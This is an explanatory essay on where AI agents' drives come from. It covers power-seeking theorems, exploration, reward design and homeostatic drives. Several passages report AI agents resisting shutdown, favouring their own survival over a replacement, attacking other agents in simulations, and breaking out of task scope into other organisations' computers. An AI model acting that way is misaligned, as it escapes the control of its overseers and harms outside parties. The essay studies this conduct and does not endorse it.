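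Their model also includes an action called HALT, which is always available and needs no resources. An agent indifferent between all final states would have no reason to prefer seizing resources to halting at once. The agent in their model seizes resources because of the goal they gave it.

### Why most reward functions count against shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues turn the claim about "a wide range of goals" into a theorem. They consider agents in simplified worlds made up of separate states, each with a reward. An optimal policy is a rule of behavior that earns as much reward as possible. They ask which first move is optimal for most of the possible ways of assigning rewards.

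Suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms and stay in any one of them. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are assigned at random to the three rooms and the "off" state. "Off" gets the 4 in only six of the 24 possible assignments. In the other 18, an agent that looks far enough ahead enters the hallway. The proof relies on symmetry. If "off" has the highest reward, swapping that reward with any room's makes that room best, so each assignment that favors "off" has three counterparts that favor a room. With 99 rooms, "off" would be best in only 1% of assignments.

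Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), emphasizes that the result comes from these symmetries and doesn't assume that machines resemble people. But what holds for most reward functions may not hold for most of the machines people build, since a programmer can give "off" the highest reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that avoiding shutdown is also different from taking power away from people. Turner and colleagues connect the two by conjecturing that farsighted agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

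According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of perfect behavior in 2022, extending the result to many imperfect decision-makers, as long as someone can redirect them from one goal to another. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent which learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. These results describe tendencies across many possible goals, so they don't show what any particular agent will do. Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't generally aim at the reward used to train them.

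### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow disputes the inference that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. He writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might well fail. Similarly, a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to improve its own mind or hoard resources.

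Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options. When it has more than two, it leans towards options that have more predictable results, keep its present desires intact, or allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources.

Some critics think that comparing options in pairs hides the effect. An agent might be able to make ten products, nine of which require a set of tools. If its favorite is drawn at random, any two products are equally likely to rank first, but nine times out of ten its best plan begins with getting the tools. Gallow accepts this kind of bias, since tools allow more choices later. Its strength in realistic situations is still in dispute. Gallow has answered critics of his random draw by asking which other distribution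 of desires they would use.

The same bias can make an agent wait. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different one of five prizes each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If the agent knows what all five are and its preferences among them are random, the first is its favorite only 20% of the time, so it lets the first day pass the other 80%. Sitting still, unlike switching off for good, often keeps options open, so even an agent with strong goals might do nothing for a long time.

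Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who loses interest in playing the piano and sells hers hasn't failed to take the means to a goal she has, because she no longer has the goal of playing. This seems right about rationality, but a program that scores every possible future by its present goals could still act to preserve them, since it would give a low score to futures in which they had changed.

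All these arguments begin with an agent that already acts on a goal. Omohundro writes about "goal-seeking systems", Benson-Tilsen and Soares define their agent as one that takes the best plan, and Turner and colleagues study policies that maximize reward. Gallow asks why an intelligent machine must have desires at all, calls this a fair concern, and sets it aside for the sake of argument. Instrumental convergence might explain why a machine that already has a goal would start many activities that nobody requested, but it can't explain how a machine with no goal would start any.

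### When does a finished agent stop?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any increase in the probability of success counts as promoting a goal, an agent that has almost certainly achieved its goal can still promote it, for example by checking its work again.

Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 1 for finishing a job and is 99% sure that it has finished. Each check lowers its payoff by 0.001 but lets it repair nine-tenths of the faults that might remain, so its confidence rises to 99.9% after one check and 99.99% after two.

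| Check | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Second | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.0009 | −0.0001 |
| Third | 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.00009 | −0.00091 |

The agent makes the first check and then stops, because the downside of a second would slightly outweigh the gain. If checks had no downside, each one would bring a tiny gain and the agent would go on checking forever, although all the checks together could never gain more than 0.01. Bostrom worries about a machine of this second kind that has made a million paperclips and keeps using resources to confirm the count.

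The cost of a check, such as the electricity the owner pays for, affects the agent only if its utility function includes that cost. A lower cost also makes the agent stop later. At a cost of 0.00001 per check, it would make three checks instead of one, so an agent with more computing power might work longer on the same job.

Today's language-model agents don't usually make this calculation. Codex's loop, for example, can end while the work is still full of mistakes. Developers can also limit the number of rounds, which stops the agent regardless of what it would gain from another check.

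Once the agent in the table has stopped, its goal gives it no reason to look for a different job, but it may return to the same one. Suppose its task is to keep a website working, and each day there is a 0.5% chance that something breaks. The longer the agent waits, the less sure it is that the site still works. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, another check becomes worthwhile after about five hours. The agent would then check again, as long as something wakes it or keeps it running. It would do this without a new message from anyone, because of an instruction it may have received a year earlier.

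### Longer tasks in 2026

Since Soares wrote his essay, AI systems have become much better at long tasks. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do on their own, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

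If Soares is right, wanting in his sense should have grown too. By his definition it almost had to, because a model can't finish many 16-hour tasks without overcoming setbacks. Longer horizons therefore hardly test his argument, and he admits that his point seems nearly tautological to him. METR also assigns every task, so its horizons measure how well a model keeps working on a task, not whether it would start one without being told to.

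A stronger prediction is that models will treat the limits people set as obstacles to get around. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) introduces a test of this for agents that work through a command line. Each agent works in a prepared file system with tools, logs, written policies and running services, and has little encouragement to misbehave. The researchers count how often it resists shutdown, acquires resources or takes related shortcuts. They collected 168 samples per model, so if a model misbehaved in 5% of them, its true rate could plausibly be about 2% to 9%. Small differences between models could therefore easily be due to chance.

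During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which agents went beyond the scope of their tasks, including by breaking into other organizations' computers. These incidents fit Soares's prediction better than rising time horizons do, because some of the agents got past limits meant to contain them. But the agents were already working on tasks people had set up, so the incidents are evidence about how far an agent may go once it has started.

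## Must a drive be built in, or can training and environment supply it?

Instrumental goals serve a first goal, which a machine has to get from somewhere. Animals get theirs from evolution, and nobody has to teach a newborn to suck or to cry when it is cold. A designer could copy this by writing a few drives into a machine before it learns anything. Or the designer could train the machine on useful tasks and later find that it had picked up tendencies to explore, persist or protect itself.

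### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks that a machine that learned as a brain does would need some drives from the start. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, begins life with random, unhelpful outputs and improves through learning. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, does jobs that the genes specify. It steers the learning subsystem by sending it the signals it learns from, including reward.

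On this account, the learning subsystem first produces a thought, such as going to the kitchen for cake. Circuits that have learned from experience then predict what would follow, such as a sweet taste. The steering subsystem rates the thought using these predictions and its own information about hunger and pain. A thought with a good rating stays and can begin to control the muscles, while one with a bad rating gives way to another. The ratings also train the learning subsystem to produce better-rated thoughts.

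Byrnes uses this to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status. Their learning machinery is broadly similar, but their steering subsystems reward different things. A goal such as getting out of debt can't be in the genes, because the steering subsystem can't represent debt. Such a goal develops from simpler drives and years of learning. But Byrnes thinks all motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. This is close to Hume's view, with the brainstem in place of the passions.

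Byrnes thinks most human drives are optional for a machine. He points to highly intelligent people with very unusual social instincts, and infers that intelligence doesn't depend on drives such as sympathy or guilt. Programmers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a bank balance. Curiosity is his main candidate for a drive that a machine can't do without, though he is tentative even about that. A machine that hasn't learned anything yet can't work out that exploring will be useful, so something has to make it explore. Once it has learned enough, it can look for information because information is useful, and its designers could probably switch the curiosity off.

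He also suspects that curiosity alone would be too undirected. A curious machine might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people. Newborn babies seem to have a built-in tendency to attend to things such as human speech, and the machine may need one too.

There is good evidence that evolution gave animals an innate drive to explore. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe hungry rats that explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Learning that exploration leads to food doesn't easily explain such behavior, because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned this. A learned reward also loses its appeal if what it predicts stops following it, whereas exploration stays rewarding. A machine, however, might come to explore in some other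 way.

### Exploring without being curious

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares separates three things that people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviors that help in finding things out. He expects capable machines to need the behaviors but thinks reasoning could supply them. Likewise, a robot that fetches coffee could avoid trucks without fearing death, by reasoning that being crushed would stop it from fetching coffee.

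In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer known as Gwern makes the stronger claim that exploration is a skill like any other, which a network will learn if it raises reward and not otherwise.

Exploring can raise reward even when novelty itself earns nothing. For example, a visitor to a town knows a restaurant she would rate 6, while an unfamiliar one is equally likely to be a 2 or a 9, for an average of 5.5. If she is staying one night, she should go to the restaurant she knows. Over two nights, going there twice gives her 12, but starting with the unfamiliar one gives her 13 on average. Half the time she finds a 9 and goes back, for a total of 18, and half the time she finds a 2 and switches, for a total of 8.

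*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) turns this idea into a training method that accounts for the chance to try again and gives no bonus for exploring. Programs trained this way performed better, and their actions stayed more varied, than those trained with a standard method that pays a bonus for varied actions. But in Craftax, a larger open-ended game, the two methods performed about equally well.

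Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested when exploration appears. They trained a small language model to play a slot machine with three arms, each with its own hidden chance of paying out. The model played each machine for a number of rounds before a new one replaced it, and was rewarded only for payouts. In a second test, the model had to cross a grid representing a frozen lake without falling into holes. The table shows the model's scores when each machine or lake lasted for different numbers of rounds. Random play scores 0 and play with perfect knowledge scores 1.

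| Average rounds before a change | Slot machine | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

When the machine changed, on average, after every round, what the model had learned about it was rarely useful, and the model did no better than chance. The slot-machine score also fell to about zero when Rentschler and Roberts cut the model's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32. These results fit Gwern's account that exploring is worthwhile only if the world stays the same for long enough and the agent can remember what it found.

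But the model didn't gather its own training data. Rentschler and Roberts generated it by choosing actions at random, and filled the model's memory with random play before each test. Their experiment shows that reward alone can teach a model to explore once someone has supplied varied experience, but not how an untrained model would get that experience. A reader of Soares's essay raised the same problem, granting that a superintelligent machine could behave curiously by planning but asking "how do you get there?"

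The dispute is therefore mostly about the beginning of learning. Byrnes, Soares and Gwern all accept that a knowledgeable machine could explore without curiosity. Gwern lists several substitutes for curiosity in the early stage, including random actions, practice in simulation, the pooled experience of many copies, and records of what people have done. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, but engineers could load a trained network into a robot cat in its first minute.

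Random actions are the simplest substitute, but they fail when success requires a long sequence of correct moves. If a lock opens only after 20 consecutive correct moves, each chosen from four options, an agent moving at random would need about a trillion attempts on average. A drive that rewarded partial discoveries could make the problem manageable. Language models avoid much of this difficulty because they learn from text by people who had already explored the world. Byrnes's argument is strongest for a machine that can't learn from others' exploration, and even that machine needs only some source of varied activity, which may or may not be curiosity.

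### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that a designer who builds drives into a machine does not necessarily get the best results by rewarding exactly what the machine is for. They simulated simple animals on a grid and distinguished fitness, the score they gave an animal's whole life, from reward, the signal the animal learned from during that life. They then tried thousands of reward functions to see which one led to the highest fitness.

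In one world, food was in one corner and water in another. The animal gained a point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions that the researchers tried over lives of 75,000 steps, this one did best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

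The top row matters most because the animal was hungry again one step after each meal. A hungry animal's reward improved by 0.04 when it drank, although drinking did not increase its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalized thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because animals that were too averse to thirst drank so much that they ate too little.

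The other world contained two boxes, and the animal could eat only if it opened a closed box and ate immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry animal −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The animal therefore kept opening boxes for half its life without getting any food. When food appeared, it began eating at a high rate at once because it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, which an animal rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

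The best reward function based purely on eating still made the animal explore. It subtracted 0.01 for each step the animal spent hungry. The animal started with value estimates close to zero for all its actions, so any action it tried soon looked slightly worse than those it hadn't. The robot in the earlier example stayed still because movement carried a penalty, but this animal lost reward for being hungry whatever it did. Animals that received zero when hungry did much worse.

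Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an agent can do better with a well-designed internal reward than with only the goal that reward serves, because the reward compensates for the agent's limitations. An animal that could foresee every consequence of drinking wouldn't need a separate reward for it. The simulated animals learned slowly, by trial and error, so a small reward for a useful intermediate step saved them a lot of time. This suggests that more capable machines may need fewer built-in drives.

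These experiments also weaken the contrast between built-in drives and those that come from the environment. The simulated animal had its reward function from its first step, but the search selected that function for its performance in a particular world. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation where births and deaths determine which reward functions persist. Smaller rewards for movement evolved when food was scarcer or its location changed from time to time, and evolution stopped when food was too plentiful.

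### Tools that nobody rewarded

A single reward can lead to many kinds of activity. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an area with walls, ramps and movable boxes. The hiders received 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Apart from a penalty for leaving the area, there were no other rewards, so agents were not rewarded for touching a box.

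At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together and locking them in place to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to get in by using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. The researchers expected no new strategies after this. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the spare boxes before they built anything.

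The hiders built their shelters during the first 40% of each game, while the seekers couldn't move and neither team received any reward. The hiders had learned that building leads to reward later, though somebody who saw only that part of the game might credit them with a drive to build. Each team's improvements also gave the other team a new problem, so their behavior kept changing although the reward function stayed the same.

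Baker and colleagues compared training on hide-and-seek with intrinsic motivation, meaning reward that an agent gets for its own learning or influence. On several tests of skills such as navigation and construction, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or performed better, but the differences weren't drastic.

Competition therefore made separate drives for exploring or using tools unnecessary, but the agents still needed a reward, and the researchers decided what counted as winning. The agents' first moves also had a built-in source, because their networks output probabilities for the possible actions and the program used these to pick one. When the layout of the environment varied less randomly, the agents went through fewer stages and sometimes found less sophisticated strategies.

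### Bred to be useful

An animal's ancestors all had to survive long enough to reproduce, so its drives and abilities all developed in the service of survival, whereas developers keep a model's parameters because they give good results on training tasks. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, builds an argument on this difference in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026). A model can be copied, paused or replaced without interrupting the development of AI, and the usual training objectives don't measure whether it lasts. Drexler therefore expects what he calls responsive agency, in which systems apply their intelligence when somebody gives them a task or a role. He adds that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

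He compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people have bred for usefulness and good temper. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry makes a similar argument and distinguishes two meanings of "goal". For an evolved creature, it means a bundle of drives that persist across situations, including a deep impulse to preserve itself, while for a program it means a narrow target that depends on the context. Boudry concludes that if nobody asks today's systems anything, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time."

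Readers objected to the claim that an agent without instructions would just sit there. They argued that agents now pursue goals for hours, and pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The incident shows that a system without an animal's drives can do a lot of damage while pursuing a narrow goal. But people had given these agents a task, so an agent that runs on a timer is a better counterexample.

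Breeding for usefulness also doesn't guarantee passivity. Owners value a guard dog that barks at a burglar without waiting for a command. If customers prefer assistants that notice problems unasked, companies will train and release models that do so. Drexler's argument is better evidence against a drive for survival than against initiative. He says only that survival drives don't arise by default, and allows that reinforcement learning, design choices or the pursuit of profit could produce behavior that resembles them. Language models could also acquire such behavior by imitating their training text, much of which comes from people who want to stay alive.

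### What each stage of training teaches

A language model's training usually starts with predicting text. The model is given part of a document and assigns probabilities to the next token. The lower the probability it gave the actual token, the larger the penalty. Its prediction has no effect on what comes next in the document, so this training doesn't expose it to the consequences of acting or waiting. But it learns how people in the text behave, which includes making plans, pleading for their lives and getting bored. This may bias it towards activity, because people write far more about what they did than about hours when they did nothing. At this stage the model also hasn't learned to leave anything to a user. Given a question, it may answer it or write ten more, as if continuing an exam paper.

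Instruction tuning then trains the model on example conversations between a user and an assistant. The model learns to take turns by writing the assistant's part and ending it with a stop token, which leaves the next message to the user. But it gets little practice in saying nothing, because the examples nearly always contain a reply. That would help to explain why models in Kozachek and Srivastava's invented office wrote that they needed an instruction, yet kept reading files when they could have called "finish".

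Developers next train the model with reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing a program. The model works in an agent loop and receives a reward at the end if, for example, the program passes its tests. A model that gives up at the first error gets no reward, so training strengthens whatever kept the model working in successful attempts. The model also learns to stop once it has succeeded. But each episode begins with a task, and the model doesn't run between episodes. This training can therefore make a model much more persistent without giving it any practice in starting work on its own. It may even reduce undirected activity, as it did when Ye and colleagues trained a small model to complete tasks.

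Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, describe a general way to reason about these effects in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a model as containing many patterns of thought, including motivations, that compete for influence over its behavior. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it.

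Suppose a model has two equally strong tendencies when a test fails: to try another fix, which leads to success in 60% of tasks, or to give up and report back, which leads to success in 40%. If each round of training multiplies a tendency's influence in proportion to its success rate, the tendency to try again will have more than 98% of the influence after ten rounds. Real training follows a more complicated rule, but it also favors the more successful tendency. Training would not directly strengthen or weaken a tendency to start new projects between tasks, because that tendency cannot affect the reward. It could still change as a side effect, since the same parameters produce all of the model's behavior.

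Selection acts on behavior, so very different motivations can do equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a model that wants reward or something closely tied to it, a model that has another long-term goal and behaves well in training to keep its influence, and a model with a patchwork of narrower motivations that happen to add up to good behavior. All three could answer the user and stop. If a loop kept calling them without a task, the first might do nothing because no reward was on offer, the second might start working towards its goal, and the third might follow whatever habit the prompt triggered. Developers therefore can't tell from good behavior in training which of these models they have. The answer depends partly on how easily each kind of motivation forms, which nobody can yet measure well.

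This also qualifies Drexler's argument. A model can acquire a tendency to protect itself even if survival isn't in its training objective, as long as the tendency accompanies something that earns reward. Experiments have to determine whether this has happened.

### Agents that wouldn't cross the poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid without telling them to survive. Moving took 2 units of energy, staying still took 1, and reaching a food source gave 50. Agents that ran out of energy were removed. They could also share energy, kill one another for it, or use 150 units to produce offspring.

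In the best-known part of the experiment, the researchers told each agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one condition and led through poison in the other, where the researchers also warned the agent in the prompt that it would die soon if it stepped on the poison. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model complied.

| Model | Safe path | Path through poison |
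|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 33.3 |

The fall from 100% to 33% applies to three of the eight models. Averaged over all eight, compliance fell from about 94% to 65%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials. The difference for any single model could be due to chance, but that is less likely when several models show the same drop.

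The agents may have reasoned from the prompt that they should avoid the poison because a dead agent can't collect treasure. But the prompt also said that the poison lay on the way to the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure should have tried to cross, since a small chance of getting there is better than none. It might first have looked for a way round. GPT-4o spent an average of 11 of its 20 steps moving sideways or otherwise not going north, which would fit either such a search or reluctance to die.

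In another part of the experiment, two agents with no task stood next to each other, with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

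GPT-4o attacked less when it thought it was playing a game, which the researchers suggest points to a genuine survival instinct. The drop is at least as good evidence against one, because a drive is supposed to operate whatever the current task, and this one nearly disappeared when a sentence presented the situation as a game. The same drop would be expected if the agent was imitating how people behave in different kinds of story. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steadiness fits a drive better, but the evidence is weak because there were only six trials per condition.

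The prompt also suggested survival more strongly than the phrase "no survival drive programmed" implies. It told agents that they would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others to get it. It listed their descendants and the number of steps they had survived, and asked them to describe their "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami found similar behavior when they removed the word "kill", but they kept the rest. A cleaner test would call energy "points" and death "the end of the record", and leave the rules the same. If agents then stopped trying to maintain their energy, the wording had influenced their behavior more than the situation had.

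Wording also had a large effect in other experiments. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models favor their own survival when deciding whether a newer system should replace an existing one. Telling them that the new model was a fine-tuned version of the old one, meaning the same model with further training, lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% for one Qwen model, from 33.2% to 16.7% for another Qwen model that reasons before answering, and from 54.8% to 36.5% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The drop could come from imitation or from reasoning, since replacement by a close descendant is arguably less of a loss. The rates remain well above zero, so the added information doesn't remove whatever produces them.

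*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the models imitating how people write about survival. That is a plausible explanation of the talk, but imitation can still be harmful, because an agent that imitates a desperate character can abandon its task or attack another agent.

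Imitation, with some reasoning from the prompt, explains most of these results without a general survival drive. But while the simulation ran, the energy agents had something that worked like a drive. The program reported each agent's energy at every step, and the models nearly always responded by looking for food. They had learned that tendency from human text, and the environment gave them an energy level to act on. How strongly they acted on it depended on the model. Once food was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1 mini agents settled down, while GPT-4o agents kept roaming the grid.

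## How is a drive built from an internal shortage?

Masumori and Ikegami's agents relied on a language model to respond to a low energy level by looking for food. An engineer can build this kind of drive without a language model. The engineer needs an internal variable that drifts over time and a *set point*, the value at which the drive is satisfied. The engineer also needs a rule that turns the gap between the two into a drive, and a way of favoring actions that have closed the gap before.

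For the foraging robot, the variable might be battery charge and the set point 100%. An hour of collecting objects lowers the charge to 40%, and this 60-point gap strengthens the drive to recharge until it outweighs the drive to collect. The robot then goes to its charging post, because docking there has closed the gap before. The drive weakens as the battery fills, and the robot stops charging at 100%. It then goes back to collecting, which lowers the charge again.

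The drift away from the set point matters as much as the set point, because a robot whose battery never ran down would charge once and then have no reason to return to the charger.

### From body temperature to robots

In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other variables within narrow limits. Shivering and sweating regulate temperature automatically, but an animal short of water has to find some. The psychologist Clark Hull extended the idea to learned behavior in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). He proposed that a shortage creates a drive, and that whatever an animal does just before the drive falls becomes a stronger habit. In his formula, the tendency to act is the strength of the habit multiplied by the drive. So when its drive is zero, a rat has no tendency to go to food, even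 if it knows where the food is.

Hull's theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it had trouble explaining some ordinary facts. Animals eat and drink before they are short of anything. People work for money, which doesn't itself reduce hunger. Food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it reduces the shortage. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) set out to explain these facts in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*.

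Roboticists borrowed the basic mechanism anyway. In the late 1990s Cynthia Breazeal at MIT built Kismet, a robot head with large eyes and movable ears and lips. It had three drives: a social drive satisfied by people, a stimulation drive satisfied by toys, and a fatigue drive. Each had a comfortable range in the middle of its scale. If nobody came near, the social drive drifted towards one end, and Kismet began looking for faces and put on a sad expression, which tended to attract people. If somebody came too close or moved too fast, the drive moved towards the other end and Kismet turned away. Fatigue built up while Kismet was awake. Eventually it closed its eyes, and the other drives returned to their comfortable range.

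Kismet thus sought company without being instructed to, and could also have too much of it. Its drives were emulated, in that nothing in the machine ran short when it was alone. Breazeal had programmed a number to drift and connected it to the robot's behavior, which was enough to make the robot active.

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner applied the same principle more widely in his Psi theory, and the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed it into a computer architecture called MicroPsi. An agent of this kind has bodily needs, such as energy, water and freedom from damage, and three others:

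- Certainty falls when the agent's predictions fail, and exploring can restore it.
- Competence falls when the agent fails at something, or expects to, and rises when it succeeds.
- Affiliation falls when others reject the agent, and signs of acceptance, such as a smile, restore it.

An agent with a full battery may therefore still have something to do. If it has just failed to open a door, its need for competence might lead it to practice on an easier one. The theory is hard to test as an account of human psychology, because it has many adjustable parameters and most of its predictions aren't numerical. That matters less to an engineer, who can choose the parameters.

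Needs can also lead a robot to speak. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) reviews experiments with a simulated version of the robot Reachy, which had internal variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity. The robot produced invented two-syllable words, and a simulated caregiver responded in ways that changed its needs. Reachy learned to associate particular words with particular needs and the objects that satisfied them. How well it learned depended on the timing of the caregiver's responses and on whether they followed from what it had said.

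### Reward as a shrinking gap

Kismet's designer decided which behavior served which drive. Keramati and Gutkin wanted an agent that could discover this for itself by reinforcement learning, so they defined reward in terms of the shortage.

Write *hᵢ* for the current value of each internal variable and *sᵢ* for its set point. The drive *D* measures how far the whole set of variables is from the set points:

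*D* = (Σᵢ |*sᵢ* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The reward for an action is the fall in *D* that it brings about:

*r*ₜ = *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁

If the exponents *n* and *m* are both 2, *D* is the ordinary straight-line distance. An agent that is 60 units short of energy and 80 short of water then has a drive of √(60² + 80²) = 100. The table shows the reward it would get for eating or drinking various amounts.

| Action | Energy gap afterwards | Water gap afterwards | *D* afterwards | Reward |
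|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat 60 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Drink 60 | 60 | 20 | 63.2 | 36.8 |
| Drink 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Drink 160 | 60 | 80 too much | 100 | 0 |
| Drink 200 | 60 | 120 too much | 134.2 | −34.2 |

The agent gets more reward from 60 units of water than from 60 units of food because it is further from its set point for water. If it drinks past the set point, it loses some of that reward, and if it drinks far past it, the result is a punishment. Because the drive grows with distance from the set point in either direction, it limits the activity it starts.

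A shortage of one thing also lowers the reward for getting another. Eating 60 units of food earns a reward of 60 if the agent isn't thirsty, but only 20 if it is 80 units short of water. If both exponents were 1, *D* would be the sum of the gaps, and thirst would not affect the value of a meal. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, where hunger inhibits sexual behavior and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

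With both exponents at 2, an agent that lacks only food gets the same reward from a bite however hungry it is. To make food worth more to a hungrier agent, *n* must be larger than *m*. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive from a single gap is the square of the gap. Reducing the gap from 20 to 10 then gives a reward of 400 − 100 = 300, while reducing it from 60 to 50 gives 1,100.

The same setting makes the agent cautious. If it is 10 units short and can have 5 for certain, it earns 100 − 25 = 75. A coin toss between 10 units and nothing provides the same average amount of food but earns only 50 on average.

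### An agent that rests

When every variable is at its set point, *D* is zero and can't fall further, so no action can earn a positive reward. Actions that move a variable away from its set point earn a negative reward. If moving uses energy, the agent does best to stay still until the variables drift from their set points.

But if moving doesn't affect any variable, moving and resting both earn zero, and the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties, as it did for the indifferent robot.

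Keramati and Gutkin show that counting later rewards for less keeps such an agent from starving itself in order to enjoy a meal, and gives it a reason to eat promptly when it is already short. Without this discounting, letting a gap of 10 open gives a reward of −10 and closing it gives 10, so the agent loses nothing by going hungry first. An agent that is already short would also get the same total reward whether it ate now or next week. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, opening a gap of 10 and closing it one step later gives −10 + 9 = −1, so the agent is better off not doing it.

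They also prove a more general result. Let γ be the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward, and consider the paths that lead an agent from an initial drive *D*₀ to its set points. The total reward along such a path is:

Total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ) × (*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change *D*₀, so when γ is less than 1 it maximizes reward by keeping all the later drives small, which means keeping the variables near their set points. When γ equals 1, the second term vanishes and every path gives the same reward, including one that nearly kills the agent.

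### Acting before anything is missing

An agent that has learned to predict a shortage may act while all its variables are still at their set points. In Keramati and Gutkin's main example, experimenters gave rats a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves up in advance.

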